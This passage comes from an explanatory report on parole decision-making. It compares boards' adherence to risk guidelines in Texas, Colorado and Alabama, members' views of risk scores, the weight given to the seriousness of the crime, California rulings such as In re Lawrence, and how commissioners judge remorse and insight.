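A low-risk prisoner was barely more likely to get parole than a very high-risk one, and less likely than a moderate-risk one. The board's decisions changed during the year, though. It granted parole to nobody at very high risk from May to July 2020, so all 29 grants to that group came earlier. In May 2025 the grant rates were closer to what one would expect, at 24% for low risk, 10% for high and none for very high. Even so, the board refused about three in four of the applicants its own assessment rated safest. *Parole applicants' low-risk status has little effect on outcomes* (Holmes, 2026) reports on a more recent analysis by the American Civil Liberties Union, which doesn't suggest much improvement.

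Grant rates can also shift quickly around a change in membership. Just after a new chair was appointed in July 2025, Alabama's board granted 32.4% of requests over two days of hearings, up from 18.1% in June (Alabama Political Reporter, 2025). The new chair did not attend either day, and two days are too few to show a trend.

West Virginia's board, like Alabama's before the revision, granted parole far less often than its guidelines recommended. Wang (2025), in *parole guidelines comparison*, charts both states month by month in 2023 or 2024. She had to get West Virginia's figures through a public records request.

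### Texas stays inside its ranges

The Texas Board of Pardons and Paroles gives the opposite impression. It considered 68,694 cases with a guideline score in the 2025 fiscal year, and its approval rate fell inside the recommended range at all seven levels:

| Guideline level | Cases | Approved | Recommended range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (least favorable) | 146 | 8% | 0–20% |
| 2 | 5,224 | 24% | 15–35% |
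| 3 | 12,662 | 28% | 25–40% |
| 4 | 17,033 | 34% | 30–45% |
| 5 | 14,954 | 41% | 35–50% |
| 6 | 15,590 | 53% | 45–70% |
| 7 (most favorable) | 3,085 | 78% | 65–100% |

The approval rate rises at every level, so the score, or the facts behind it, clearly matters. The board is on the strict side of its own guidelines, since all seven rates are below the middle of their ranges. But the ranges are wide and apply only to the overall approval rate at each level, so a panel that approved 53% of level 6 cases at random would comply.

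Texas has also changed its ranges. A consultant drew up the original set in 2001, and the board adopted a new one in 2015, citing newer data and evidence. The board said it expected the change to narrow the gap between actual and recommended approval rates. Members receive monthly figures comparing their own approval rates with the ranges, which may encourage them to stay within them, though they don't see the running totals when they vote on a case.

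If Texas had a yes-or-no guideline like Colorado's, the direction of most departures would depend on which levels meant "release". The natural choice is levels 6 and 7, the only levels where the middle of the recommended range is above 50%. The board would then have refused 7,946 people against the advice and released 16,744 against it, so 68% of departures would be toward release. If the guideline instead favored release from level 3 up, the same decisions would include 37,108 departures toward denial and 1,257 toward release, so 97% of departures would be toward denial.

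The board is the same in both readings, and only the line between "release" and "refuse" has moved. Departure rates are therefore no basis for ranking boards, and the gap between Alabama's 87% and Colorado's 69.5% doesn't show that Alabama's members now respect their guidelines more. The rate depends on where the designers drew the line, whether there is a neutral category, whether the crime counts toward the recommendation, and how many of the inputs the members supply themselves. Kappa corrects for how often the board grants parole and how often the guideline recommends it, but not for these other differences.

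### One board over eleven years

Comparing a board with itself over time is safer, as long as the guideline stays the same. Colorado has used its matrix since September 2012, though the state revised the underlying risk scale in 2015. Ford applied the same rules for selecting cases to all eleven years. Members' agreement with the guideline stayed between 69% and 74%, but the direction of their departures changed. The table shows selected years, with the two kinds of departure calculated from his percentages as shares of all hearings.

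| Year to June | Guideline favored release | Board released | Departures toward denial | Departures toward release | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 49.8% | 32.3% | 22.5% | 5.0% | 72.6% |
| 2017 | 48.8% | 35.4% | 19.9% | 6.5% | 73.6% |
| 2020 | 53.0% | 56.5% | 11.4% | 15.0% | 73.5% |
| 2021 | 57.1% | 55.6% | 15.6% | 14.1% | 70.3% |
| 2023 | 55.4% | 33.3% | 26.3% | 4.2% | 69.5% |

In the year to June 2020, the board released more people than the guideline recommended, and 57% of its departures were toward release. It released 32% of the people it was advised to refuse, compared with 9.5% three years later. The rate of agreement with the guideline doesn't show how the release rate changed. It was almost identical in 2017 and 2020, even though the board released 35% of applicants in one year and 57% in the other.

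Ford attributes the rise in releases to efforts to find more suitable candidates as the state tried to reduce its prison population, and then to COVID-19. So members can depart mostly toward release when there is outside pressure to release more people, even without a new guideline or theory of risk.

He suggests that the reversal after 2021 may have happened because the temporary release practices wound down or because the prison population had changed since the pandemic. The guideline results give little support to the second explanation. The guideline favored 57.1% of applicants in 2021, 54.2% in 2022 and 55.4% in 2023, while the board's grant rate fell from 55.6% to 39.3% and then to 33.3%. If the applicants had become much worse candidates for parole, it was mostly in ways that the thirteen items don't measure.

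## What do board members say about risk scores?

Colorado's board members often go against the guideline, but members elsewhere rarely speak against risk scores themselves. Most call them useful. Their objections are usually about how much a score should count or what it leaves out about the person in front of them.

*The Continuing Leverage of Releasing Authorities* (Ruhland, Rhine and colleagues, 2016) reported the Robina Institute's 2015 national survey of parole boards. Of the 40 boards that answered a question about risk tools, 36 (90%) said they used one, compared with 48% of boards in 1991 and 73% in 2008. California's board was one of the four that said no, but it may have been thinking only of statistical tools, because it relies on psychologists who interview prisoners and write reports on their risk of violence. Jennifer Shaffer, the board's executive director, described this system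 in *Parole Board Members Weigh In*, a set of interviews by Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that advocates changes to parole.

The Robina survey also asked the boards' chairs for their own opinions. About 87% of the 31 who answered agreed that risk tools are essential to informed release decisions. Most also thought that guidelines make decisions fairer and more consistent, but 45% thought that relying on guidelines limits members' discretion too much.

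The favorable answers probably overstate the chairs' real support. The boards' professional association had endorsed the survey, and five of the survey's six statements about tools and guidelines were favorable. People tend to agree with survey statements, and a chair who disagreed with these might have looked out of date. The tendency to agree may also have inflated the 45%, but the wish to look modern would have lowered it.

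### The crime comes first

It's harder to give a flattering answer when ranking factors, because moving one up means moving another down. Twenty-nine chairs ranked 17 factors in order of importance, and these are the average ranks of ten of them:

| Factor | Average rank (1 = most important) |
|---|---|
| Nature of the present crime | 3.4 |
| Severity of the present crime | 3.7 |
| Prior criminal record | 5.4 |
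| Disciplinary record in prison | 5.7 |
| Risk score | 6.0 |
| Taking part in prison programs | 7.0 |
| Victim's input | 8.5 |
| Psychologists' reports | 8.9 |
| Prisoner's demeanor at the hearing | 11.0 |
| Prosecutor's input | 14.3 |

Seventeen of the 29 chairs put the nature or severity of the crime first. The risk score ranked fifth, but its exact place doesn't mean much, because many scores already include the two factors just above it, the prior record and conduct in prison. A chair who ranks the record above the score may want the record to count twice, or may prefer reading the record to reading a number.

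Ruhland finds similar priorities in earlier research, where members cared mostly about time served and the severity of the crime, along with criminal history and the victim's views. She considers the focus on the crime closer to retribution than to rehabilitation. She notes that boards commonly refuse prisoners parole at their first eligible date because members doubt that the prisoners have served enough time.

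One reanalysis of interviews with board members examined, among other questions, how a member's philosophy of release affects the factors they use. This matters for interpreting the surveys because members who give the same answer may use the risk score differently. Suppose one member thinks parole should depend on whether the prisoner has changed, and another thinks it should depend on whether the punishment is sufficient. Both can honestly call the score essential, but the second may not look at it until the prisoner has served what seems like enough time.

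### What members say scores are good for

In *Dealing with Dangerousness* (2003), Dobry quoted nine current and former colleagues on the Parole Board for England and Wales. One of them, the criminologist Carol Hedderman, called statistical tools "a good starting point" and said they were more reliable than clinical judgment, certainly when that judgment is used alone. But she said a tool can't show "whether that individual will conform to the stereotype".

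On this account, the score is a check on a member's instinct. It can also give members common terms for talking to each other, which helps because a panel of three might include a judge and a psychiatrist. Mollie Weatheritt, who trained new members, taught them to look first at static risk and then at dynamic risk. Another member, Dick Whitfield, described colleagues on panels testing each other's views, often vigorously.

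Board members have reasons to use risk scores as protection from blame, though they don't volunteer that they do. Jonathan Ogletree, a member of the Kansas board and president of the Association of Paroling Authorities International, told Arnold Ventures that members were losing their jobs over unpopular decisions even when they had followed the right process. A low score would help a member defend a release that went wrong. Chairs seem to see some protection for the whole board too, since 90% of them told the Robina survey that boards' future credibility depends on evidence-based practice.

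A score can also provide a reason for a refusal that the member would have made anyway. In *The Perils of Parole Hearings*, Shammas describes the first hearing of a man serving life in California, where a commissioner refused him parole. The first reason the commissioner gave was that the board's psychologists had rated the man a "moderate" risk of violence, which was "not good". Shammas found the refusal unsurprising, because most people serving life who got parole did so only after more than one hearing. The rating may therefore have had little to do with the outcome.

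### Which complaints are right?

Some risk tools use only static factors, as Hedderman said tools normally do, but others include needs that can change. In the Robina survey, 23 boards used the Static-99, a static scale for men convicted of sex offenses, and 13 used the Level of Service Inventory-Revised, which includes changeable needs, as do the scales in Colorado and Texas. A member who dismisses a score as unchangeable may be wrong about the score in the file. But even a score that includes changeable needs is out of date if nobody has redone it since the prisoner changed.

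Prisoners can also change in ways that no item on the scale records. Under the previous version of Colorado's scale, about 63% of the high-risk band reoffended, or 630 of every 1,000 people. If some sign of change, such as a long and stable commitment to a treatment group, appeared in 20% of those who reoffend and 40% of those who don't, then 126 of the 630 and 148 of the other 370 would show it. Of the people who showed it, 46% would reoffend, which is well below 63% but still slightly above the medium band's 42.5%. The board member also has to be right that the sign is twice as common among people who don't reoffend, which is hard to learn from memory.

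Another complaint is that a score describes a group, while the board has to decide about one person. The National Institute of Corrections, a federal agency that trains new board members, agrees that boards "make predictions about individuals, not groups", and concludes that they should use other information besides the score. The complaint is a good argument against relying on the score alone, but not for ignoring it. A member's hunch is also based on a group, the prisoners the member remembers, and nobody has counted how many of them reoffended. The complaint is strongest when the member knows something that separates the prisoner from others with the same score. For example, if a man has had a stroke and can't walk, and the scoring tool doesn't count illness, his score is probably too high.

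The institute adds that a tool's predictions apply to people like those in the sample researchers tested it on, which gives members a better objection. Ruhland and colleagues calculated that about 24% of the tools boards were using had not been tested on prisoners in their own state. Of the 15 boards with a tool developed in-house, only eight said they had tested it locally. A borrowed tool may rank prisoners in roughly the right order and still get the percentages wrong. If 40% of people in a band reoffended where the tool was built, but only 25% do in the state that borrowed it, members who rely on the original figure will overestimate the band's risk.

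In some states, members also have reason to distrust scores because they can't see how the tool works. Only 27 of the 36 boards that used tools said the tools were available to the public or to researchers. In 19 of 37 jurisdictions, prisoners couldn't review and contest their scores. If a clerk's mistake about a past arrest raised a prisoner's score there, the prisoner would have no way to challenge it, despite being the person most likely to notice it. Ogletree mainly asked for training in how to use the tools properly, which he said lacks funding. Without training, members may not know which of these problems affects their own tool.

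Other objections misunderstand the tools. Stephen Murphy, a member quoted by Dobry, said that the board would not release anyone if there were "any doubt about the risk of a serious offence". No score can meet that standard, because none gives a risk of zero, and no interview can meet it either. Murphy didn't really apply it himself, since he also said that up to 5% of parolees had gone back to prison for reoffending, and that the board was keeping some people in prison who might never have reoffended.

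The California commissioner's "not good" may be a misreading too, because "moderate" has no fixed meaning without a rate and a definition of the outcome. Colorado's 42.5% rate for the medium band includes people who only broke a parole condition, whereas a California psychologist's rating is about the risk of violence. A member who moves between the two systems, or who goes by the ordinary sense of the word, could easily mistake two very different risks for the same one.

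The complaint about lost discretion also doesn't describe most guidelines well. *The Future of Parole in America* (2017) describes them as advisory only, and finds that they frequently fail to create a genuine presumption of release at first eligibility. Colorado's members departed from theirs in about three hearings in ten. Perhaps the chairs who complained minded having to explain their decisions or have others compare them with a standard. Those are real burdens, but members can still decide as they like.

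### What members say and what boards do

In the Robina survey, 31 of 35 boards said they considered low-risk prisoners for release at the earliest possible time. But Alabama's board refused about four in five of its low-risk applicants during most of the 2020 fiscal year, and Colorado's board released low-risk people only slightly more often than high-risk people. The boards may still have answered truthfully, since considering someone for release doesn't commit a board to releasing them. Serin and Wardrop (2017), in a guide to myths about parole, say that boards don't regard all low-risk prisoners as appropriate for release.

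A score can also matter a great deal to members and still explain little of the outcome. Suppose a board has 1,000 applicants, half low-risk and half high-risk. It refuses 800 because of their crimes, 400 from each group, and looks closely at the scores of the other 200. It releases 90 of the remaining 100 low-risk applicants and 50 of the remaining 100 high-risk ones. Its members will sincerely say that the score made a big difference, but a researcher comparing overall grant rates will find a gap of only eight points, 18% for low-risk applicants and 10% for high-risk ones.

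Decisions can also match risk scores when members ignore the scores. A member who never looked at the score but disliked long criminal records would still release more low-risk than high-risk prisoners, because the record is part of the score. Texas's approval rates rise steadily with its guideline level, but this alone doesn't show that members there pay attention to the number.

Rieger and Serin (2024), in *Parole Decision-Making and Empirical Practice*, surveyed 62 board members in the United States and Canada. Most used validated tools. Members claimed to consider all available information equally, whether or not it was related to suitability for release. When asked further questions, however, they showed a good understanding of which factors have evidence behind them and how much weight each should get. Some still gave considerable weight to remorse, victims' input and the seriousness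 of the crime, which have less support as predictors.

It's hard to see how members could give everything equal weight while knowing that some of it deserves much more. They probably say "equal consideration" because it is the legally safe answer. Colorado law, for example, lists at least eleven things the board must weigh, and a member who admitted to skimming one of them might be admitting to a breach of duty. If so, members are describing what they think they are supposed to do.

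The members' good understanding of the evidence suggests that many departures from risk scores don't come from ignorance about what predicts reoffending, and that more teaching about this might not change decisions much. But members who agree to fill in a researcher's questionnaire may be better informed than those who don't.

All of these samples are small. The United States has about 500 parole board members, according to Arnold Ventures. Even if Rieger and Serin had drawn their 62 members at random from that group, a result of 50% could be off by about 12 points either way. The 31 chairs are a fair share of all chairs, but a chair can't report how each colleague votes. The members whom Arnold Ventures and Dobry quoted spoke under their own names, so they were very unlikely to admit to ignoring the score.

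For that reason, members' admissions of discomfort are more informative than their praise of the tools. Yaa Yeboah, who had recently joined the board in England and Wales, told Dobry that releasing people who had been dangerous was "a mixture of fear and compassion", and that the fear was of getting it wrong. A low score may reduce that fear but can't eliminate it, since some low-risk people reoffend. Refusing parole avoids it, because nobody will ever find out whether the prisoner would have reoffended.

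## How much does the seriousness of the original crime count?

In all 35 states that Wang surveyed, boards must consider the seriousness of the crime, the prisoner's criminal history, or both. Hawaii looks like an exception. Its rule lists nine grounds for refusing parole, such as misconduct or a poor parole plan, and the crime matters only if the prisoner has continued the same behavior in prison. But Hawaii's board also sets prisoners' minimum sentences, which judges do in other states, so it can weigh the crime then.

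Boards can do very different things with the crime once they have considered it. These examples come from the Prison Policy Initiative's *Release standards and guidelines for discretionary parole systems, 2025* (2025), a compilation of statutes and rules:

| State | Role of the crime's seriousness |
|---|---|
| Nevada | The board's standards must provide "greater punishment" for people who committed serious crimes |
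| Alaska | The board may release someone only if release would probably not diminish the seriousness of the crime |
| Montana | Whether release would diminish the crime's seriousness is one of 18 listed factors |
| Nebraska | The board must release an eligible prisoner unless there is a substantial risk of breaking parole conditions, or more treatment or training inside would help substantially |
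| California | The panel must grant parole unless the prisoner is currently an unreasonable danger to society |

Alaska, Montana and New York are among the six states with wording of this kind. A board member in Alaska may have to refuse parole even to a prisoner they are certain is harmless, while a member in Nebraska has no obvious ground for refusing a harmless prisoner they think deserves more punishment.

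### What case files show

Parole board chairs ranked the crime first in a Robina Institute survey, but studies of real decisions in Oklahoma, Connecticut and Texas found it relatively unimportant. Conduct in prison and predictions of future conduct mattered more. Caplan cites these studies in *What Factors Affect Parole* (2007), a review of the research, but still includes crime severity among the main influences on release.

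Differences between sentencing systems may explain part of this. In a Pennsylvania study of 743 cases from 1977–78, the board released 84.7% of the prisoners, and conduct in prison best predicted its decisions. At the time, the board regarded the judge's minimum sentence as the punishment for the crime and refused parole only for misconduct or dangerousness, or to aid rehabilitation. Wisconsin had no minimum sentences, and a 1990 study found that its board members gave more weight to the seriousness of the crime and the prior record. Two states could differ for many reasons, but research from 1978 found that boards in states without minimum sentences often "set time" as a judge would.

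A 1979 New Jersey law required release at first eligibility unless the evidence showed that the prisoner was likely to reoffend, so deserved punishment should have played no part. In an experiment published in 1999, Turpin-Petrosino gave ten hearing officers simulated cases over 12 months, varying whether there had been a plea bargain and whether the crime had aggravating features. The type of crime still influenced the officers more than anything else. They tended to release people convicted of drug crimes and burglary and to refuse those convicted of robbery or assault, and a sexual assault conviction "practically guaranteed parole denial".

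The officers also tended to release prisoners whose sentences seemed too severe and to refuse those whose sentences seemed too lenient. Turpin-Petrosino concluded that they were correcting sentences that didn't fit the crime. The officers may have believed that violent crimes predict more crime, but that belief doesn't easily explain this pattern. Ten officers is a small sample, though, and Caplan warned that much of the research he reviewed was already more than 20 years old.

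Huebner and Bynum (2006) looked at differences within one kind of crime. *Analysis of Parole Decision Making Using a Sample of Sex Offenders* followed 511 men in a Midwestern state who received prison sentences for sex crimes committed in 1998 and became eligible for parole before August 2004. The study used Cox models, which estimate how each factor changes a prisoner's chance of release at any given time. Men who had assaulted very young children were less likely to get parole than men with older victims. Older prisoners and those with misconduct records were also less likely to get parole.

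The files can't show whether members thought an assault on a small child deserves more punishment or thought the man was more likely to do it again. The result for older men is more surprising, because risk tools such as Colorado's rate older people as lower risk.

In Texas, Wang found no notable difference in recent grant rates between broad categories of violent and nonviolent crime, though the state doesn't define the categories clearly. Equal grant rates wouldn't mean that seriousness had no effect on time served. Suppose everyone becomes eligible after a quarter of their sentence, and the board releases half of the applicants at every hearing, whatever their crime. A burglar with a four-year sentence gets his first hearing after one year, and a robber with a 40-year sentence gets his after ten. The robber serves longer even though the board ignores his crime, because his longer sentence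 delays his eligibility. He may also wait longer for another hearing if he is refused, since the maximum wait in Texas has depended on the crime too.

### New York's refusals

New York's board gives reasons that are much more openly about the crime. In *Toward a Fairer Parole Process*, Heller, Green and colleagues (2021) analyzed the 168 refusals that the Vera Institute of Justice collected from interviews between 2009 and 2021. The refusals involved 122 people serving life sentences, some of whom appear up to four times.

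The researchers recorded each prisoner's scores on COMPAS, the risk tool that New York uses, and the reasons that the commissioners gave. In 85% of the transcripts, the person had low scores for violence and arrest. Another 10% didn't mention those scores, so about 94% of the transcripts that did mention them gave low ones. The reasons for refusal were as follows:

| Reason given | Share of refusals |
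|---|---|
| Seriousness of the crime only | 60% |
| Seriousness of the crime and public safety | 30% |
| Public safety only | 10% |

Among the 40% of refusals that mentioned public safety, only 3% involved a high score for violence and arrest.

These transcripts are enough to prove that New York commissioners refuse people whom the state's own tool rates as low-risk, and that they often give the crime as the only reason. But because they are all refusals, they can't show how much a low score helps. (Heller and colleagues had received only five grants, which they left out.)

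The sample probably also overstates how often the board generally cites the crime. The transcripts came from the Parole Preparation Project, which helps people serving life sentences, usually after the board has denied them parole. Heller and colleagues acknowledge that these people's crimes were probably more serious than average.

Since 2017, the board has had to explain its refusals in detail, and the rules require an individual reason for any departure from a low COMPAS score. One panel wrote in 2021 that the low scores "must be weighed against the magnitude of your crime". Heller and colleagues object that reasons like this have no bearing on public safety. That's true, but New York law makes the seriousness of the crime a ground for refusal in its own right. Another panel linked a prisoner's crime to domestic violence and told him that "you still come across as having an inflated opinion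 of yourself". That panel at least tried to connect the crime with present danger, whether or not it did so well.

The 60% figure doesn't show how many commissioners were thinking about punishment. Only about 11% of New York refusals are overturned on appeal, often over technicalities such as failing to mention a factor the board must consider. A commissioner who fears a prisoner but can't explain why has good reason to cite the crime instead, because its seriousness is on record, while a low risk score would contradict a prediction that the prisoner is dangerous.

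### Montana's stock phrases

Montana's parole board uses the same wording for many different people in its monthly reports. Wang repeatedly found refusals for "Nature and/or Severity of Offense(s)", followed by "Parole at this time would diminish seriousness of the offense". The second phrase turns a factor from the state's statute into a statement. "At this time" suggests that parole might be acceptable later, but the prisoner doesn't learn when, or what would have changed by then.

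Repeated wording makes a decision hard for anyone else to check, though it doesn't prove that members gave the case little thought. A panel could discuss someone for an hour and then choose a phrase from a list. A court addressed this problem in Alaska, where the board must give the basis for a refusal. In *Frank v. State*, the board had listed five reasons for refusing parole to a man who robbed a taxi driver and shot him dead in 1979. The court found that most of them were not specific enough and ordered the board to give better ones.

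### Why a serious crime can go with a low score

The seriousness of a crime depends mainly on the harm it did, not on how likely the person is to reoffend. Someone who did terrible harm once, in circumstances that are unlikely to recur, may be less likely to reoffend than someone who steals every month. People who commit the worst crimes also get longer sentences, so they tend to be much older when a board can release them, and most people commit less crime as they age.

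There is some evidence from Mississippi that making more prisoners eligible for parole needn't lead to much more crime. In 2021 the state extended eligibility to more prisoners, including some convicted of crimes it classes as violent. Gebriel and Ndiaye (2026) report in *They Just Denied Me*, a brief for the advocacy organization FWD.us, that 97% of the newly eligible people did not return to prison with a new sentence within three years of release. But this figure doesn't count arrests or returns to prison for breaking parole conditions, and it covers only people the board chose to release. It also doesn't separate homicide from other crimes, so we can't tell from it how safe it is to release people who have killed someone.

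Boards may treat the crime as a sign of danger even when the prisoner's risk score is favorable. Safe & Just Michigan's *Paroling people who committed serious crimes*, a brief by a group that wants the state to change its parole process, describes Michigan prisoners who had served their minimum sentences but been refused parole, some of them six times or more. Many had favorable scores, and a large proportion had committed homicide or sex offenses. According to the brief, the board refused these people because their crimes made them seem dangerous.

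This belief could be reasonable even if people who have killed someone rarely reoffend, because some new crimes are much worse than others. Suppose that out of 1,000 people released after a murder, 150 reoffend and 20 of those commit a serious violent crime. Out of 1,000 released after a theft, 600 reoffend and 10 of those commit a serious violent crime. A tool that predicts any reoffending will rate the first group as far safer, but a member concerned mainly with serious violence has more reason to worry about that group. Colorado's scale can't show which group is more likely to commit serious violence, because it counts technical violations as reoffending. The argument is weaker in New York, where the low scores in the Vera sample covered violence as well as arrest.

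### Has the judge already punished the crime?

Critics say these refusals punish people twice, and Wang calls them "a second sentence". She argues that the judge has already dealt with the crime, and that a sentence allows parole because the judge or legislature wanted the release date to depend on later developments, such as whether the prisoner accepts responsibility and completes programs.

Gebriel and Ndiaye add that the board overrides the legislature when it decides that the statutory minimum isn't enough. They call boards that do this "shadow sentencing bodies", because these boards decide on punishment without the protections of a courtroom. In New York, for example, a prisoner can't have a lawyer at the interview. A woman formerly imprisoned in Missouri told Gebriel and Ndiaye that she wasn't sure whether her hearing had lasted nine minutes or eleven.

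The usual reply is that a judge who imposes 25 years to life has imposed a life sentence, which the law allows the board to consider ending after 25 years. A prisoner whom the board refuses at that point is still serving the original punishment, not a new one. If the legislature had wanted everyone to leave after 25 years unless they were dangerous, it could have said so, as Nebraska's has come close to doing. Nevada's legislature has instead told the board to make punishment part of its standards. Alaska's board must consider whether a prisoner's sentence is unjustifiably different from others imposed in similar circumstances, which makes sense only if the board has some responsibility for getting the punishment right.

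I think the reply rebuts the claim that these refusals are a second punishment in the strict sense, but it doesn't show that boards are good at deciding how much punishment is enough. It's more convincing where no judge has set a minimum term, as in Wisconsin at the time of the 1990 study, because somebody has to decide how much prison time the crime deserves and the board is the obvious choice. It's less convincing in New York, where the court sets a minimum term after hearing the case and the board then considers the seriousness of the crime again.

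Prisoners often complain that the crime is the one thing they can't change. A New York prisoner told Gebriel and Ndiaye that the board was still refusing him over a crime he had committed almost 38 years earlier. But if the board is deciding on punishment, the number of years served does change between hearings, so it could consistently refuse someone after 25 years and release them after 30, even if the person hadn't changed. A board that reasons like this should have some idea of how many years the crime deserves. If it gives the same reason at every hearing, the prisoner can't tell whether release is near, and nobody else can check whether similar crimes lead to similar terms. Gebriel and Ndiaye cite a 2019 survey of 409 people whom New York's board had refused, a third of whom had been eligible for parole for between five and 20 years.

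### California's limit

When a California prisoner was serving life with the possibility of parole, the board first decided whether the prisoner was safe to release, then used a matrix based on the seriousness of the crime to calculate a base term. The California Supreme Court's *In re Lawrence* (2008) shows what happened when governors were dissatisfied with the result.

Sandra Davis Lawrence killed her lover's wife in 1971, was a fugitive until 1982 and received a life sentence after a trial. She had no earlier criminal record, and in prison she earned two degrees and had almost no disciplinary trouble. The board first found her suitable for parole in 1993. It set her term at 204 months, the longest in the matrix, and took off 40 for good conduct, which left 13 years and 8 months.

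California's governor can reverse the board's decision, and Pete Wilson did so in 1994, citing both public safety and the public interest in a "punishment proportionate to the seriousness of the crime". The board found her suitable for parole three more times, in 2002, 2004 and 2005, and governors reversed it each time. By 2002 she had served about 18 years, well over the 152 months (12 years and 8 months) that the board then calculated. In 2004, Arnold Schwarzenegger wrote that she had killed for an "incredibly petty" reason, which was "reason enough to pose an unreasonable risk to public safety".

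California courts uphold such a decision if there is "some evidence" for it, a very low bar. The state's lawyers argued that the evidence only had to show that the crime was worse than the legal minimum for that offense. Lower courts had been using this test and getting arbitrary results. One decided that a murder was especially aggravated because a man had shot his ex-girlfriend in an isolated place and then gone home to watch television. Another found nothing especially aggravated about the crime of a man who had struck his accomplice's 76-year-old grandfather on the head with a chisel and then shot him twice.

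The court held that the evidence must show that the prisoner is dangerous now. The crime can support that conclusion, but even an especially bad crime isn't enough by itself. Something else in the prisoner's history, or in their present attitude and mental state, must show that the crime is still relevant to how dangerous they are. In Lawrence's case, five psychologists had concluded in 12 evaluations since 1993 that she was no longer a significant danger, so the court ruled that the governor had no basis for keeping her in prison.

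Under the court's ruling, the seriousness of the crime still mattered. A separate opinion in *In re Lawrence* explains that seriousness mainly determined the base term and so could delay release, but that the board needed a link to current danger to refuse parole outright. This partly answers the double-punishment argument, since the board could punish the crime, but only up to a term it had to calculate.

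The ruling also depends on California's statute, under which the board was normally supposed to set a release date. New York judges couldn't simply adopt the ruling, because their statute makes the seriousness of the crime a separate condition for release. The Prison Policy Initiative notes that California panels still may not refuse parole solely because of the severity of the crime, unless the danger the person posed at the time remains.

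That exception leaves boards a lot of discretion. On the same day that it decided Lawrence's case, the California Supreme Court ruled against another prisoner in *In re Shaputis* (2008). He had murdered his wife after years of violence against her and their children. The court concluded that, despite years of rehabilitation programs, he had failed to take responsibility for the murder or gain insight into his violence, and that this was enough evidence that he was still dangerous.

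## How do members judge remorse and insight?

After the *Shaputis* ruling, "lack of insight" quickly became a standard objection to releasing people serving life in California. *How parole boards judge remorse* (Young and Chimowitz, 2022) reports that the governor cited it in 12% of his reversals of parole grants before the ruling and in 78% the following year. Part of the increase may be a change of wording, because after the *Lawrence* ruling a governor who would once have cited only the crime needed another reason.

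Remorse is distress about a wrong that the person accepts having done. California's rules list signs of it, such as trying to repair the damage, helping the victim, or understanding the "nature and magnitude" of the crime. Accountability means accepting one's own part without shifting blame. Insight is the prisoner's explanation of why they committed the crime and what has changed since. California's rules didn't mention insight, but the state supreme court held that insight came under the prisoner's attitude toward the crime, and said there was "no special formula" for expressing it. In *In re Rogowski* (2025), the California Court of Appeal repeated that the board should consider insight, along with the crime and progress in prison, when it decides whether someone is dangerous now.

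Commissioners often treat these ideas as the same, but a prisoner can show one without the others. In August 2025 a California panel refused parole to Lyle Menendez, who, with his brother, had murdered their parents. A commissioner said the panel accepted that his remorse was genuine, but that he still showed traits like "deception, minimization", according to California Insider's *Lyle Menendez Denied Parole a Day After Brother's Release Rejected*.

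The Massachusetts board drew a similar distinction in June 2026, when it refused to release Jose Colon, who shot and killed state trooper George Hanna in 1983. CBS News (2026) reported that Colon fought back tears at his hearing and said he was "ashamed of what I did". *Mass. parole board denies release for trooper's convicted killer* (Sudborough, 2026) reports that he accepted responsibility and appeared remorseful, but maintained that he had closed his eyes before firing and never meant to hurt Hanna. That is hard to believe, since he hit Hanna several times, and the board found that his version lacked "full accountability". The board also doubted his claim to have been sober for 30 years, and an evaluation had found him likely to reoffend, so his lack of accountability may not have decided the case.

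Published decisions don't always show what was wrong with a prisoner's answers. In the Massachusetts Parole Board's *Record of Decision in the Matter of Paul Jones* (2026), members wrote that they had asked Jones about his motive for strangling a 16-year-old girl in 1996 and that he "appeared to lack insight and candor", but they didn't include his answers. Readers can't tell whether he blamed someone else, contradicted the record or spoke badly unless they watch the recording of the hearing. The board encouraged him to take a victim empathy course, though he was already on the waiting list.

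### What the questions are looking for

Shammas counted 141 uses of the word "insight" in the transcripts of the 20 California hearings he chose to observe, or about seven per hearing. Young and Chimowitz interviewed 25 commissioners, about a third of those then working in the state, and asked how they recognized remorse.

Most of the members started with the crime. They expected the prisoner's story to match the official record and his own earlier accounts. One commissioner was troubled by a man who remembered firing once when the autopsy had found two bullets. They also wanted detail. One prisoner brought several job offers and a thick binder of achievements, including what the deputy commissioner thought was a four-year degree. When the panel asked how he had reacted to his victim's screams, he kept answering that he had "made a bad judgment", and the panel refused him parole. Some commissioners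 ask for the victim's name, and react badly if the prisoner doesn't know it or lists himself among the people the crime hurt.

Commissioners also wanted the prisoner to find the cause of the crime in himself. They respond well to an account of a drinking problem and how he overcame it, while an account of poverty or abuse can sound like an excuse. This is partly reasonable, because a panel can ask whether someone has stopped drinking but can't do much about the neighborhood he grew up in. It becomes unfair when the prisoner has to leave out a true and relevant outside cause to sound responsible.

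Commissioners also distrusted polished answers. One described a prisoner's remorse as "a dissertation that he's memorized for two weeks". Another advised prisoners to go over their statements repeatedly, but not to sound rehearsed.

Other commissioners looked for what they called "criminal thinking". One prisoner showed his panel that he had covered his gang tattoos with a large cross. The commissioner counted this against him, because tattoos break prison rules. Another prisoner had talked someone out of a stabbing but hadn't reported it because he was "not a rat", and a commissioner concluded that he hadn't learned anything.

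Young and Chimowitz argue that because commissioners can't know what a prisoner feels, they check whether the prisoner sees crime and prison the way the system does. The tattoo story supports this argument well, since leaving a gang is surely better evidence about future violence than breaking a rule on tattoos. The stabbing story supports it less clearly. A commissioner could reasonably worry about someone who wouldn't warn the authorities of a planned attack, though a prisoner who informs on others may be putting himself in danger. Commissioners probably told the interviewers about their most memorable cases, which may not be typical.

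In *Gaining Insight, Changing Attitudes and Managing 'Risk'*, Hannah-Moffat and Yule (2011) studied release decisions for women in Canadian federal prisons for violent crimes. They examined which characteristics were associated with release and how board members reconciled a past that couldn't change with their worries about future danger. Members judged whether a woman understood her crime and its triggers, and whether she had learned other ways of handling them. If she can explain what led to the crime and how she would now avoid that, members have a reason to think she is less dangerous than the crime suggests, even though she can't make it less serious.

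### Can members recognize remorse, and does it predict anything?

Judging remorse can improve forecasts only if remorseful people reoffend less and members can tell who is remorseful. There is little evidence for either.

Young and Chimowitz reviewed research on lying and on reading emotions to assess whether people can recognize remorse. Studies of lying have found only weak cues, none of which reliably reveals a lie. Judges in one study interpreted the same eye contact or slouched posture in opposite ways. Most experiments on remorse don't show whether people can recognize it, because the researchers assume that certain signals show remorse and then test whether those signals change people's decisions. Faked remorse may also be harder to detect than an ordinary lie, since there is often no fact to check it against.

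Young and Chimowitz found that researchers had rarely tested whether remorse prevents crime. The closest studies are of guilt and shame. Prisoners who felt more guilt reoffended less, while those who felt more shame reoffended more in one study and about as much as other prisoners in two others. A board member can't easily tell whether a weeping prisoner feels guilt or shame.

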